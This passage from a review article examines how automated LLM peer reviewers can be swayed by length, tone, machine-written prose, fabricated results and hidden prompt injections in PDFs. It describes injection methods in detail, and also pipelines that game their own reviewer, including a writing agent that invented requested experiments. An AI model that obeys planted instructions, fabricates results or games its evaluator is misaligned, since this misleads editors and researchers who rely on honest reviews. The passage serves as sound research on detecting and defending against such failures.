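*MMReview* (2025) found that models gave higher scores to longer papers, and that this pattern didn't match human scores well. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), which used economics papers, the models' quality ratings rose with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell. Longer papers often contain more experiments and robustness checks, so they may deserve some of the increase. The mismatch with human scores suggests that they don't deserve all of it, but doesn't show that length is the cause. Length isn't decisive, since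 the machine-written papers in the simulation by Li, Gu and colleagues scored higher than the human ones despite being shorter.

The two large rewriting experiments don't show whether length raises the score. Li, Wang and colleagues didn't include length among the six features they varied, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their rewriting model to keep it about the same. A proper test would compare papers' scores before and after adding text that contains no new information, or before and after cutting repetition.

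### Are human reviewers any better?

Human reviewers react to presentation too, but the evidence is older and thinner. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite three studies:

- In a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, academics gave lower ratings to abstracts in non-native-like English than to the same content in native-like English. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.
- Saposnik and colleagues reported in 2014 that submissions to the journal *Stroke* from non-English-speaking countries had lower acceptance rates, even after adjustment for other differences. This was an observational study, so other differences between the papers may remain.
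- Sayegh and colleagues found a modest association between writing style and recommendations in a simulated peer review in 2024.

The experiment on native and non-native style partly repeats the first of these, with models in place of people. The models seem less biased than the human reviewers, but the comparison is loose because the models read whole papers and the people read only abstracts. Models and people can't be compared on tone, because neither Macharla Vasu and colleagues nor Li, Wang and colleagues had people score the rewritten papers. People may well penalize hedging too.

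### Why would wording change the score?

Automated reviewers may favor a confident tone because of their training. If better papers usually sound more confident, a model trained on many papers and reviews could learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality. Li, Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which automated judges marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, even when they were equally correct. This suggests that the bias isn't specific to research papers. But none of these experiments tested its cause, which would require training similar models on data with and without the association between confidence and quality.

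Another possibility is that reviewers rely on the abstract. The abstract experiment shows that a short text at the start can shift the whole review, and Li, Wang and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Du in which changing only the style of the title altered the scores for the same abstract. The abstract experiment doesn't show that reviewers neglect the rest of the paper. To test that, researchers could attach the same pair of abstracts to longer and shorter versions of one paper, or move the reworded passage to a later section.

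Automated reviewers that see only the manuscript may also rely on tone because they can't check the evidence behind a claim, and an author's confidence is some guide to how strong that evidence is. Macharla Vasu and colleagues withheld figures and appendices from their reviewers, which may have made wording matter more. Li, Wang and colleagues supplied complete PDFs and still found an effect, so missing figures can't be the whole explanation. Neither team gave the reviewers code or experiment logs. If the effect shrank when reviewers could see them, that would be good evidence for this explanation, and supplying them would be a more promising remedy than another instruction to ignore style.

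## Do automated reviewers favour machine-written papers?

Automated reviewers often score machine-written papers higher than human-written ones on the same topics, a preference that human judges didn't share in the main experiment. Most of the evidence suggests that these reviewers favour machine prose in general. There is less evidence that they favour papers written by the same model they run on, but no study has tested this properly on full papers.

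### Three reasons for a higher score

Self-preference is a model's tendency to give higher ratings to text that it or a similar model wrote. The reviewer may recognize its own writing and score it higher for that reason, or it may favour any predictable prose. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the words in a text. A model's own output usually has low perplexity, but another model's output or a very conventional human paper can have it too. Machine-written papers may also be better presented and deserve the higher score.

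Research on short answers, summaries and code gives some support to all three. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites Panickssery and colleagues, who linked self-preference to self-recognition, and Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges favored low-perplexity (more predictable) text whoever wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both explanations. On coding tasks, judges still favored their own answers when only highly predictable answers were compared, and the preference was stronger when they recognized the answers as their own. But raw measurements can exaggerate the bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded a control-group baseline, and general unreliability in the judges could explain the rest.

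To separate self-preference from a general liking for machine prose, researchers need several models that all write papers and all review each other's. Suppose models A and B do this, and also review some human papers:

| | Human papers | Model A's papers | Model B's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Reviewer B | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

Each reviewer scores the other model's papers 0.3 points higher than the human-written ones, and its own papers 0.5 points higher. The extra 0.2 points are self-preference. The table can't show whether the shared 0.3 points are a bias or a real difference in quality, and finding out requires human judges.

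### LLM-REVal's simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues built the most detailed test, LLM-REVal, around 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics. They produced machine-written counterparts and reviewed both sets as follows:

1. A research agent received keywords from the human papers, searched the literature, ranked its own ideas and designed experiments for the best one.
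2. The agent predicted the results of the experiments instead of running them, which would have taken too long.
3. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the paper section by section in the ICLR template, dropping references that it couldn't verify.
4. The DeepSeek-R1 committee described earlier gave each paper seven scores, and an average of 6 or more meant acceptance.

| | Human papers | Machine papers |
|---|---|---|
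| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Scored higher than its counterpart | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The 0.28-point gap is smaller than the effect of some tone changes described in the previous section. It moves the acceptance rate so much because the scores cluster around 6.

The team then asked 13 people to compare the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, without saying which paper was which. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the machine paper in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. Thirty judgments are too few to show that people prefer the human papers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the automated reviewer's strong preference for the machine ones. The team had also removed the human papers' figures and appendices to hide who wrote them, which put those papers at a disadvantage. However, the reviewer is most likely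 to have made a mistake on the pairs with the largest gaps, so people might disagree with it less often on ordinary pairs.

In later rounds, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rejected papers in response to their reviews, and the committee scored them again. The committee accepted every machine paper within two rounds of revision but still rejected 5% of the human papers after five. The low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about bias, risk, adversarial attacks and limitations. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to an aversion to critical statements.

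That explanation is plausible but poorly supported. ICLR's human reviewers had given the persistently rejected papers only about 5 out of 10, although the conference accepted one of them. The team used a word list to identify critical papers, but the list includes "gap", "drop" and "challenging", which are common in ordinary abstracts. Among the machine papers, those with more of these words scored higher. Li and colleagues think this is because the machine papers framed the same topics more positively.

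The researchers attribute the overall gap to writing style. The machine papers were shorter, used longer words and had a much higher proportion of distinct words (0.43 against 0.26). Shorter texts repeat fewer words, so length probably explains part of that last difference. The polishing experiment in the previous section is better evidence of the effect of style, because polishing raised the scores of human papers without changing their content.

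The predicted results are the simulation's most serious weakness. A model that invents its results can make them arbitrarily clean, so the reviewer may have rewarded the results instead of the prose. The human judges saw the same invented results and didn't favor the machine papers, so this explanation works only if such results raise models' scores more than people's. The committee's moderate agreement with human scores on 100 ICLR 2025 papers doesn't show whether it favors machine-written papers, because people wrote all 100.

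### Its own prose or any model's?

Li and colleagues also had other models review the papers on three of the topics:

| Reviewer | Human papers | Machine papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek models wrote the papers, yet Gemini showed the largest gap. This is good evidence against self-preference as the main cause, though papers from only one model family can't rule out a small effect.

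The best crossed data come from *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2024). Five models wrote abstracts for existing papers, and the same five then chose between the machine-written and the human abstract of each paper for a literature review. The prompt kept the lengths similar. Żatuchin reanalyzed these choices by fitting an effect for each author, an effect for each chooser and a bonus γ for cases where the two were the same model:

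share choosing the machine abstract = average + author effect + chooser effect + γ (if same model)

Models chose the machine-written abstract 61.5% of the time when another model had written it and 60.5% of the time when they had written it themselves. The estimate of γ, the bonus a model gives its own writing, is therefore −1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The test had an 88% chance of detecting a true bonus of 5 points.

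The 61% figure probably understates the shared preference for machine-written text. In the runs that recorded the order of the two texts, which also covered product and film descriptions, the models typically chose by position alone on about 40% of the items. Every pair appeared in both orders, so those choices pull the total towards 50%. But this test used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a preference between two abstracts may not carry over to scores for whole papers.

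There is also some evidence from newer models that judges favour their own family. *Re-Search* (2026) studies how models arrive at research ideas in a questioning game, and its three judges rated models from their own families 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. This effect is modest, since one judge was 1.2 points more lenient towards all models, and leaving out the same-family judge didn't change the ranking. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, judges showed no meaningful preference for their own family, but they only had to decide whether a review had found a planted error, which leaves less room for taste than judging an idea does.

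### Machine-assisted papers at real conferences

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same bias in over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They classed a text as machine-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a model had produced more than 15% of it. At ICLR, scores were higher in machine-assisted reviews than in human reviews, by 0.25 points for human papers and 0.63 points for machine-assisted papers, an apparent bias of 0.38 points towards machine-assisted papers.

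Machine-assisted reviews scored machine-assisted papers more favourably, but most of this difference disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared different reviews of the same paper. The remaining difference was 0.10 points, which was not quite statistically significant. They conclude that machine-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general. Machine-assisted papers benefit more from this leniency because they made up 6.2% of the lowest-scoring papers and 2.2% of the highest-scoring ones.

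When GPT-4o wrote the reviews alone, it appeared to favour machine-assisted papers at ICLR 2025 by 0.63 points. However, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. Human reviews at ICLR averaged 5.12 for human papers and 4.15 for machine-assisted ones, so a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would appear to favour machine-assisted papers by 0.97 points on this measure. The GPT-4o result therefore seems to reflect an inability to recognise weak papers, which is still a problem for a pipeline that produces many of them.

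### Agents4Science

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues organized a conference in October 2025 with AI systems as lead authors and reviewers, which they describe in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). Three models scored the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews, and the conference accepted 48.

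| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, top 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Bianchi and colleagues don't give the experts' average score, but the gap between Gemini's scores and the experts' gives a rough upper limit. The scale stops at 6, so if Gemini nearly always scored papers higher than the experts did, the experts averaged about 3.3 or less on papers to which the AI panel had given at least 4. Gemini's review called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had shown only their positive results.

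Some of this drop would occur without any bias towards machine writing, since the experts saw only papers selected for their high AI scores. There were no human-written papers for comparison. The acceptance results also show no sign of a strong preference for machine authorship. Papers whose authors described every stage as at least 95% AI work made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, though the human experts and organizers also influenced which papers were accepted.

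### Fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers reporting invented experiments, data and figures. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed them. The team used 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter one, an average score of 7, was meant to match the conference's 32% acceptance rate.

| Instruction to the writing model | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
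|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Choose favorable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add polished statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Include a proof with a subtle gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

With every instruction, the fabricated papers did at least as well as ordinary ICLR submissions. As a reviewer, o3 raised integrity concerns about 26–51% of the fabricated papers, depending on the instruction, but still gave accepting scores to 26–52% of those it had flagged. For o4-mini that share was as high as 100%, but it flagged so few papers that each figure seems to be based on only two to seven.

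Asking the reviewers to check for fabrication in a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers raised the share flagged with integrity concerns from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues recommend that no flagged paper should pass without approval from a senior human reviewer. This would make integrity concerns affect the decision, but it would take a lot of human time, since even o3, the best detector in this test, flagged 45% of the real papers along with 82% of the fabricated ones.

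These acceptance rates can't be attributed to self-preference, because the author and all three reviewers came from the same company and the experiment had no outside reviewer or human-written fabricated papers to compare against. A simpler explanation is that the reviewers saw only the text, where an invented result looks the same as a real one.

### When the author and reviewer share a model

If a reviewer adds the same bonus to every paper by its own model, the ranking of papers within a pipeline doesn't change. But the bonus lets more papers pass a fixed threshold, and it distorts comparisons between pipelines built on different models. Any such bonus evidently didn't decide the comparison in The AI Scientist, whose OpenAI-based reviewer scored Claude Sonnet 3.5's papers above GPT-4o's.

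A bonus that varies from draft to draft is more harmful than a constant one. If the reviewer gives familiar prose higher scores, a filter will favor the drafts most typical of the model, whatever their results. Revision could make this worse, since each rewrite brings the text closer to the model's own style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which self-refinement strengthened models' preference for their own output, but that work used tasks such as translation and mathematical reasoning, not research papers.

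LLM-REVal's main experiment comes closest to testing such a pipeline, because DeepSeek models both wrote and reviewed the papers. The gaps were similar with GPT-4o and Gemini as reviewers, which suggests that using another company's model would remove little of the bias. Switching is still worthwhile because it is easy and would remove any self-preference.

In a direct test, several models would write full papers from real experiments and review all of them, and their reviews would be compared with blind human judgments of the same papers. Agents4Science has already published much of the material for a smaller version. Its reviewers were GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, which come from the three model families that its accepted papers used most, and authors disclosed which models they had used. Researchers could therefore check whether each reviewer scored its own family's papers unusually high.

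## Can hidden instructions in a manuscript sway an automated reviewer?

Hidden instructions can sway an automated reviewer, although some models are much easier to sway than others. In one controlled test, a single hidden instruction raised about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Flash's lower scores to 8 or more out of 10, but almost never did so with GPT-5.4. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have found such instructions in real papers, though the reported cases don't show that any of them changed a review. A pipeline that reviews only its own papers isn't exposed to dishonest outside authors, but text it takes in from elsewhere can still contain instructions.

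### How a hidden instruction reaches the model

A PDF stores the words on a page separately from their appearance. Software that extracts the text can therefore pick up words that a human reader would miss, such as white text on a white background or type too small to notice. A custom font can also display a harmless copyright notice where the file stores different words. In a hidden prompt injection, an author uses text like this to write instructions for any language model that reads the paper.

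The model may follow a hidden instruction because it receives the reviewer's request and the paper as one text, with no firm boundary between them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) classifies this attack as indirect injection. The manuscript's author can't change the reviewer's prompt, so they have to put the instruction in a document that the model will read.

Some hidden instructions never reach the model because the software that processes the PDF drops them. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial chatbots typically handle a PDF. Software extracts the text, removes duplicates and page headers, and cuts off the end of very long documents. It then splits the rest into chunks and passes on only those that seem relevant to the user's question. The Automated Reviewer skips most of these steps and sends the PDF's raw text to the model, including any hidden words.

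Teo and colleagues tested whether hidden instructions can sway the Automated Reviewer. They added hidden text after the conclusion of 50 rejected papers, and the reviewer's average score rose from 6.68 to 8.00. The papers were already on the accepting side of the scale, so the test shows that scores can be inflated but not how many rejections would become acceptances. When GPT-4.1 instead inferred a score from the written comments, the average rose by only 0.72 points. They think this smaller rise may be partly because the model that writes the meta-review doesn't receive the hidden instruction.

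### Instructions found in real papers

The first widely reported cases came in 2025. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries, mostly in computer science, and *Nature* confirmed them in at least 18 studies. One preprint had 186 words hidden in the space after a full stop, instructing the model to praise the paper's strengths and treat any weakness as minor. The practice seems to have started in November 2024, when an Nvidia researcher suggested it on social media as protection against harsh AI reviews.

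Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an article from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* in November 2026, after readers found an instruction hidden in white text in its data availability statement. The five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed that they had put it in the revised manuscript. If they revised the paper in response to reviewers, as is usual, the instruction could only have affected later rounds of review.

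Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case, which Nick Brown of Linnaeus University found in a preprint. An instruction to write a balanced but favorable review was hidden in a graph, in tiny text that matched the graph's color. The journal version doesn't contain it. Brown found the instruction by searching the PDF for a single common word, but this kind of search could easily miss instructions with less predictable wording.

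These cases show that some authors tried to manipulate reviews. For an attempt to succeed, a reviewer has to give the file to a model, the hidden text has to survive extraction, the model has to follow the instruction, and the reviewer or editor has to rely on the result. The retraction notice quoted by Times Higher Education does not show that any of these steps happened. The journal retracted the paper because the hidden instruction broke its rules, regardless of whether the instruction worked.

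An early test also suggests that some instructions had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added an instruction like those in the news to two rejected ICLR papers and had GPT-4o review each paper five times. The reviews still listed weaknesses. With the instruction, the papers received average ratings of 8.7 and 8, but GPT-4o also rated the unaltered versions very highly, so the instruction had little room to raise the scores. Two papers are too few to say much about how often such instructions work.

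### What controlled tests found

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 12 models and 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. They used a custom font to hide one short instruction at the start of each paper, then compared the reviews with those of the unaltered version. For nine of the models, the table shows how many papers rose from a score below 8 to 8 or more.

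| Model | Version from | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 52.8% | 57.7% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
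| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |

OpenAI's models became far more resistant to hidden instructions between 2024 and 2026, while Google's hardly changed. A developer therefore can't assume that a newer model is safer, and switching to another company's model could make the reviewer vulnerable again.

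The instruction may have had no effect on the most resistant models. GPT-5.4 gave a higher score to 7–13% of the papers in this group, but regression to the mean could explain much of that, since the group excludes papers with high initial scores.

The percentages also leave out papers that scored 8 or more before the instruction was added. At ICLR 2025, Gemini 3 Flash gave such scores to about 87% of the unaltered papers, so it would have been a poor filter even without hidden instructions. The instruction raised the scores of 62.6% of the remaining 13.3%, or about 8% of all the papers. For GPT-4o-mini at ICLR 2023, the same calculation gives 64% of all papers.

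In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) used 12 instructions and counted an attack as successful if the overall score rose by at least one point. They found high success rates with every model they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most vulnerable, at 80%, followed by Mistral Small 3.1 at 76% and Gemma 3 at 74%. GPT-4o was at 72%. The lowest rate, 46%, came from a small DeepSeek model that often failed to produce a usable review.

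The attacks worked mainly by suppressing criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reviews lost 2.6 negative points on average and gained 1.1 positive ones, while GPT-4o's lost 1.4 and gained almost none. A manipulated review may therefore look like an ordinary favorable one, without exaggerated praise.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did surprisingly badly, given that Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company and generation, resisted well in the other test. The two tests used different instructions, which may explain the difference. When Li and colleagues varied the wording for Gemini 3 Flash, some versions almost completely controlled the outcome and others had much less effect. Resistance to one crude instruction is therefore weak evidence of resistance to others. The 80% figure may also be too high. Zhao and colleagues' formal description of the attack adds the instruction to the reviewer's own prompt, although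 they say elsewhere that an attacker can only change the paper. If the experiment followed that description, the models could more easily mistake the instruction for a genuine one.

### Conferences that plant their own instructions

Conference organizers have used the same trick to catch reviewers who break rules on AI use. ICML 2026, whose planted phrases came up earlier, had two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, give the organizers' account of how they enforced it:

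1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

This check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and the organizers deleted those reviews. Of the flagged reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who have to review other people's work in return for having their own considered. The organizers rejected the 497 papers they had submitted. The other 108 flagged reviewers had no paper under review on those terms. The organizers also removed from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had more than half of their reviews flagged.

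False accusations should be very rare, because any given pair of phrases had less than a one in ten billion chance of being picked for a paper. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. But the scheme only catches careless use, because a reviewer could delete the phrases, remove the instruction, or ask the model for notes and write the review from those.

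NeurIPS 2026 adopted a similar scheme to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots, and it has caused some confusion. The Transmitter (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found a hidden instruction in the first paper he reviewed, blamed the authors for it, and recommended rejection. He changed his mind after finding one in a second paper. The organizers say they tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalize the paper, but that doesn't help if a reviewer marks it down without contacting them.

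Auer also objects that a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey thinks the scheme puts too much blame on reviewers. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* argues that conferences have grown so large and bureaucratic that reviewers naturally hand work to models, and predicts that next year reviewers will remove the hidden text before doing so. But Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, says researchers gave the scheme "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Shah isn't a neutral judge of the method, since he co-authored the paper that introduced it, *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025).

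The case for ICML's version seems fairly strong, since its reviewers had explicitly accepted the ban and chance matches were very unlikely. The objections about trust and workload are reasonable, but they don't justify breaking that agreement. The risk to innocent authors is more serious. Organizers could reduce it by warning reviewers that papers may contain planted text, though this would also alert the people they want to catch.

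### How often do models obey?

The ICML detections are better evidence than the authors' attempts that hidden instructions work in practice. In each flagged case, a model almost certainly followed hidden text during real peer review, and the reviewer apparently didn't notice.

ICML's results don't show how often models follow hidden instructions, because nobody knows how many reviewers uploaded a paper. In the organizers' own experiments before the deadline, most models followed the instructions over 80% of the time. Ma and colleagues tested the method that they say inspired ICML's scheme in seven chatbot settings between January and March 2026, and it worked in only 16% of cases. They used the chatbots' ordinary websites, which may discard some of the hidden text before it reaches the model. They were also promoting their own method, which reached 84%.

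These figures lead to very different estimates of how many reviewers broke the rules. Assuming reviewers pasted in the output unchanged, 795 detections would imply about 1,000 machine-written reviews if models obeyed 80% of the time, and about 5,000 if they obeyed 16% of the time.

A request for two harmless phrases is also easier to follow than a request for a better score. A model could insert the phrases but refuse to inflate its rating, so the 80% doesn't measure how often dishonest authors would succeed. But it suggests that models that reject crude demands for praise may still follow instructions in documents. If developers fix this more fundamental weakness, the conferences' detection schemes, which rely on it, will stop working too.

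### Defenses

A reviewer that sees each page only as an image can't read white text on a white background. Teo and colleagues' own review system receives both the image and the text of a PDF, and its average score rose by only 0.26 points when they added hidden instructions. That small rise overstates the system's resistance, because it detected the manipulation in just 8 of 50 papers and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation. If those eight papers lost four points each, the other 42 would have gained about a point on average.

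Giving the reviewer only images of the pages should work better against hidden text, but it wouldn't stop every attack. A model may still be able to read tiny text inside a figure. Zhao and colleagues also raised scores by altering figures in ways people can't see, without adding any words. They did this with small open models whose internal calculations they could inspect, which an author usually can't do with a conference's reviewer.

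Another defense is to convert the page image back into text and compare it with the text stored in the file. Any words that appear only in the file are suspicious. This should catch white text and deceptive fonts, although errors in reading equations and tables would probably cause false alarms. It can't catch an instruction printed visibly, such as one deep in a long appendix. Zhao and colleagues didn't include this method in their main comparison of defenses, so its real error rates are unclear.

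Zhao and colleagues instead search for text that resembles known attacks. Their program splits a paper into short chunks, finds those closest in meaning to a library of malicious instructions, and uses a language model to judge whether each is a real command or only discusses one. It caught 93% of the altered papers with no false alarms. A general-purpose moderation filter caught none, and a language model that checked whole papers flagged all of them, including the clean ones.

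The search also found the hidden instructions in all 17 real preprints tested, while GPT-4o found them in 11. With only 17 papers, the search's true detection rate could be as low as about 80%. Many of these preprints probably used similar wording, which helps a search based on a library of known examples. Someone who knows about the library can word an instruction differently.

The most direct solution is to make the model treat the paper only as material to judge. Telling it to do so in the prompt is easy, but that instruction competes with the hidden one. Training may work better. Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, train one model to write increasingly effective hidden instructions and another to give the same review with or without them. They report that this protects scores and rankings better than fixed defenses, including against attacks written by other kinds of model.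 It still can't guarantee resistance to methods the attacking model never discovered.

Defenses that penalize hidden text need an exception for text that conference organizers plant. An automated reviewer that treated every hidden instruction as misconduct would have flagged every paper at ICML 2026. It is safer to remove the text and review the rest, and a person can then find out who added it. Most conferences ban hidden text, but authors can still raise their scores by rewriting the visible text, which Baumann and colleagues note breaks no current conference policy.

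### When does a pipeline face this risk?

The risk from hidden instructions is clearest when a reviewer judges papers from people who benefit from a high score, as at a conference or in a competition between research systems. A pipeline that reviews its own papers normally has no outside author who could insert such instructions.

Hidden instructions can still enter a pipeline through outside text. Many pipelines search the literature, read web pages or download code, and this material may contain instructions meant for another model. The writing model could copy one into the draft, or a reviewer with web access could read it directly. A preprint written to influence a conference reviewer might then affect the assessment of a different paper. This route is plausible, but the experiments above all placed the instruction in the paper under review, so they don't show how often it would happen.

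Whether the text is hidden also matters less inside a pipeline, because an instruction in ordinary black type can do the same damage if no person checks the draft. Comparing visible with extracted text would miss such an instruction, so developers also need to screen the pipeline's inputs and keep copied passages marked as quotations. They can avoid the problems specific to PDFs by giving the reviewer clean text from the paper's source files, which the pipeline has.

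## What happens when a pipeline optimizes papers for its own reviewer?

When a pipeline optimizes papers for its own reviewer, scores tend to rise faster than quality. In one large study, repeated rewriting raised automated scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 without any new experiments. Picking the best of several drafts is less risky than revising them. In the most worrying case, a pipeline's writing agent responded to review requests for more experiments by inventing them, and got higher scores as a result.

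### Picking the best of 20 drafts

A Goodhart effect can occur without any revision. Suppose a pipeline writes 20 drafts and keeps the one that its reviewer scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Its quality will usually be less exceptional:

expected quality = *r* × expected score

Here *r* is the correlation between score and quality, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. If *r* is 0.5, the winner's expected quality is only about 0.93 standard deviations above average.

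| Drafts | Winner's expected score | Expected quality if *r* = 0.5 | Expected quality if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

More drafts widen the gap between the winning draft's score and its quality, but they never lower its quality. Under these assumptions, selection is always worthwhile as long as nobody treats the winner's score as an accurate measure of its quality.

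The formula assumes that the drafts are independent and that average quality rises linearly with score. It also requires the correlation between score and quality among the pipeline's own drafts. That correlation is probably lower than the Automated Reviewer's 0.54 on ICLR 2025 papers, since one pipeline's drafts are likely to vary less in quality than conference submissions.

The straight-line assumption fails if a particular kind of bad draft gets the highest scores. Suppose 1% of drafts contain fabricated results and the reviewer always scores those drafts highest. The top-scoring draft would then be a fabricated one 18% of the time in a batch of 20 (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 63% of the time in a batch of 100. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that selection exposes a rare scoring error only if the sample is large enough to contain it.

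Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) reported a mild version of this problem in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. Jr. AI Scientist, a University of Tokyo pipeline, tries to improve on the method in an existing paper. It wrote six papers for each of three starting papers, and one of the researchers chose the best of each six after examining the text, code and results. For one starting paper, the chosen draft scored 6 with the automated reviewer DeepReviewer. Other drafts scored 6.25 and 6.50 but contained more false numbers and claims. A pipeline that selected by score would have kept a worse paper, though this is only one case.

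### Why revision is riskier than selection

Revision can add flaws that are rare in ordinary drafts. If a reviewer favors long appendices, as in the earlier example, selection can only pick a draft that already has one, while a revising model can write one for any draft. The correlation between score and quality measured on ordinary drafts then no longer applies, because the revised drafts differ from them in the ways that raise the score. Quality could stay the same or fall while the score keeps rising.

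Wahi calls this fixed-evaluator adaptation and gives an example from a commercial system. A revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for a model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The revision did not improve the model's precision at its actual task of identifying defects.

A reviewer's errors are harmful when a writing model can trigger them more easily than it can improve the research. A pipeline can't exploit a constant error, such as an extra point for every paper, because no revision changes it.

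### A loop that changed only the presentation

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested adaptation directly on over 500 recent preprints with middling automated scores. They divided each paper into three zones. The rewriting model had a free hand with the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could reword the methods and the analysis of results but not change the facts in them, and it had to leave data, tables, figures, equations and proofs alone. Each paper then went through a loop of up to eight rounds:

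1. The reviewer wrote three reviews of the current version.
2. A model listed the complaints and the praise that recurred in those reviews.
3. The rewriting model chose from more than 20 strategies, such as expanding the discussion or presenting a weakness as a deliberate choice, and edited the paper.
4. The reviewer wrote three reviews of the new version.
5. The system kept the new version only if the reviews praised it more than the original, didn't criticize it much more harshly, and gave it a better combined result than the best version so far.

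The same model rewrote and reviewed the papers. Average scores rose from 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4, from 4.18 to 5.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5-mini. About three-quarters of the papers gained at least one point. Keeping the highest-scoring of several versions would raise scores by luck, but repeated reviews varied so little that luck can explain only about a quarter of a point.

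Most of the gain came in the first few rounds. About 31% of rounds produced a new best version, so a paper that went through all eight would have had two or three successful revisions, worth roughly half a point each. Scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps, such as tests on a single dataset, so the reviewers were still somewhat sensitive to missing evidence.

Yang and colleagues also compared their loop with simpler methods on a subset of the papers:

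| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper after one round of reviews | +0.33 | +0.25 |
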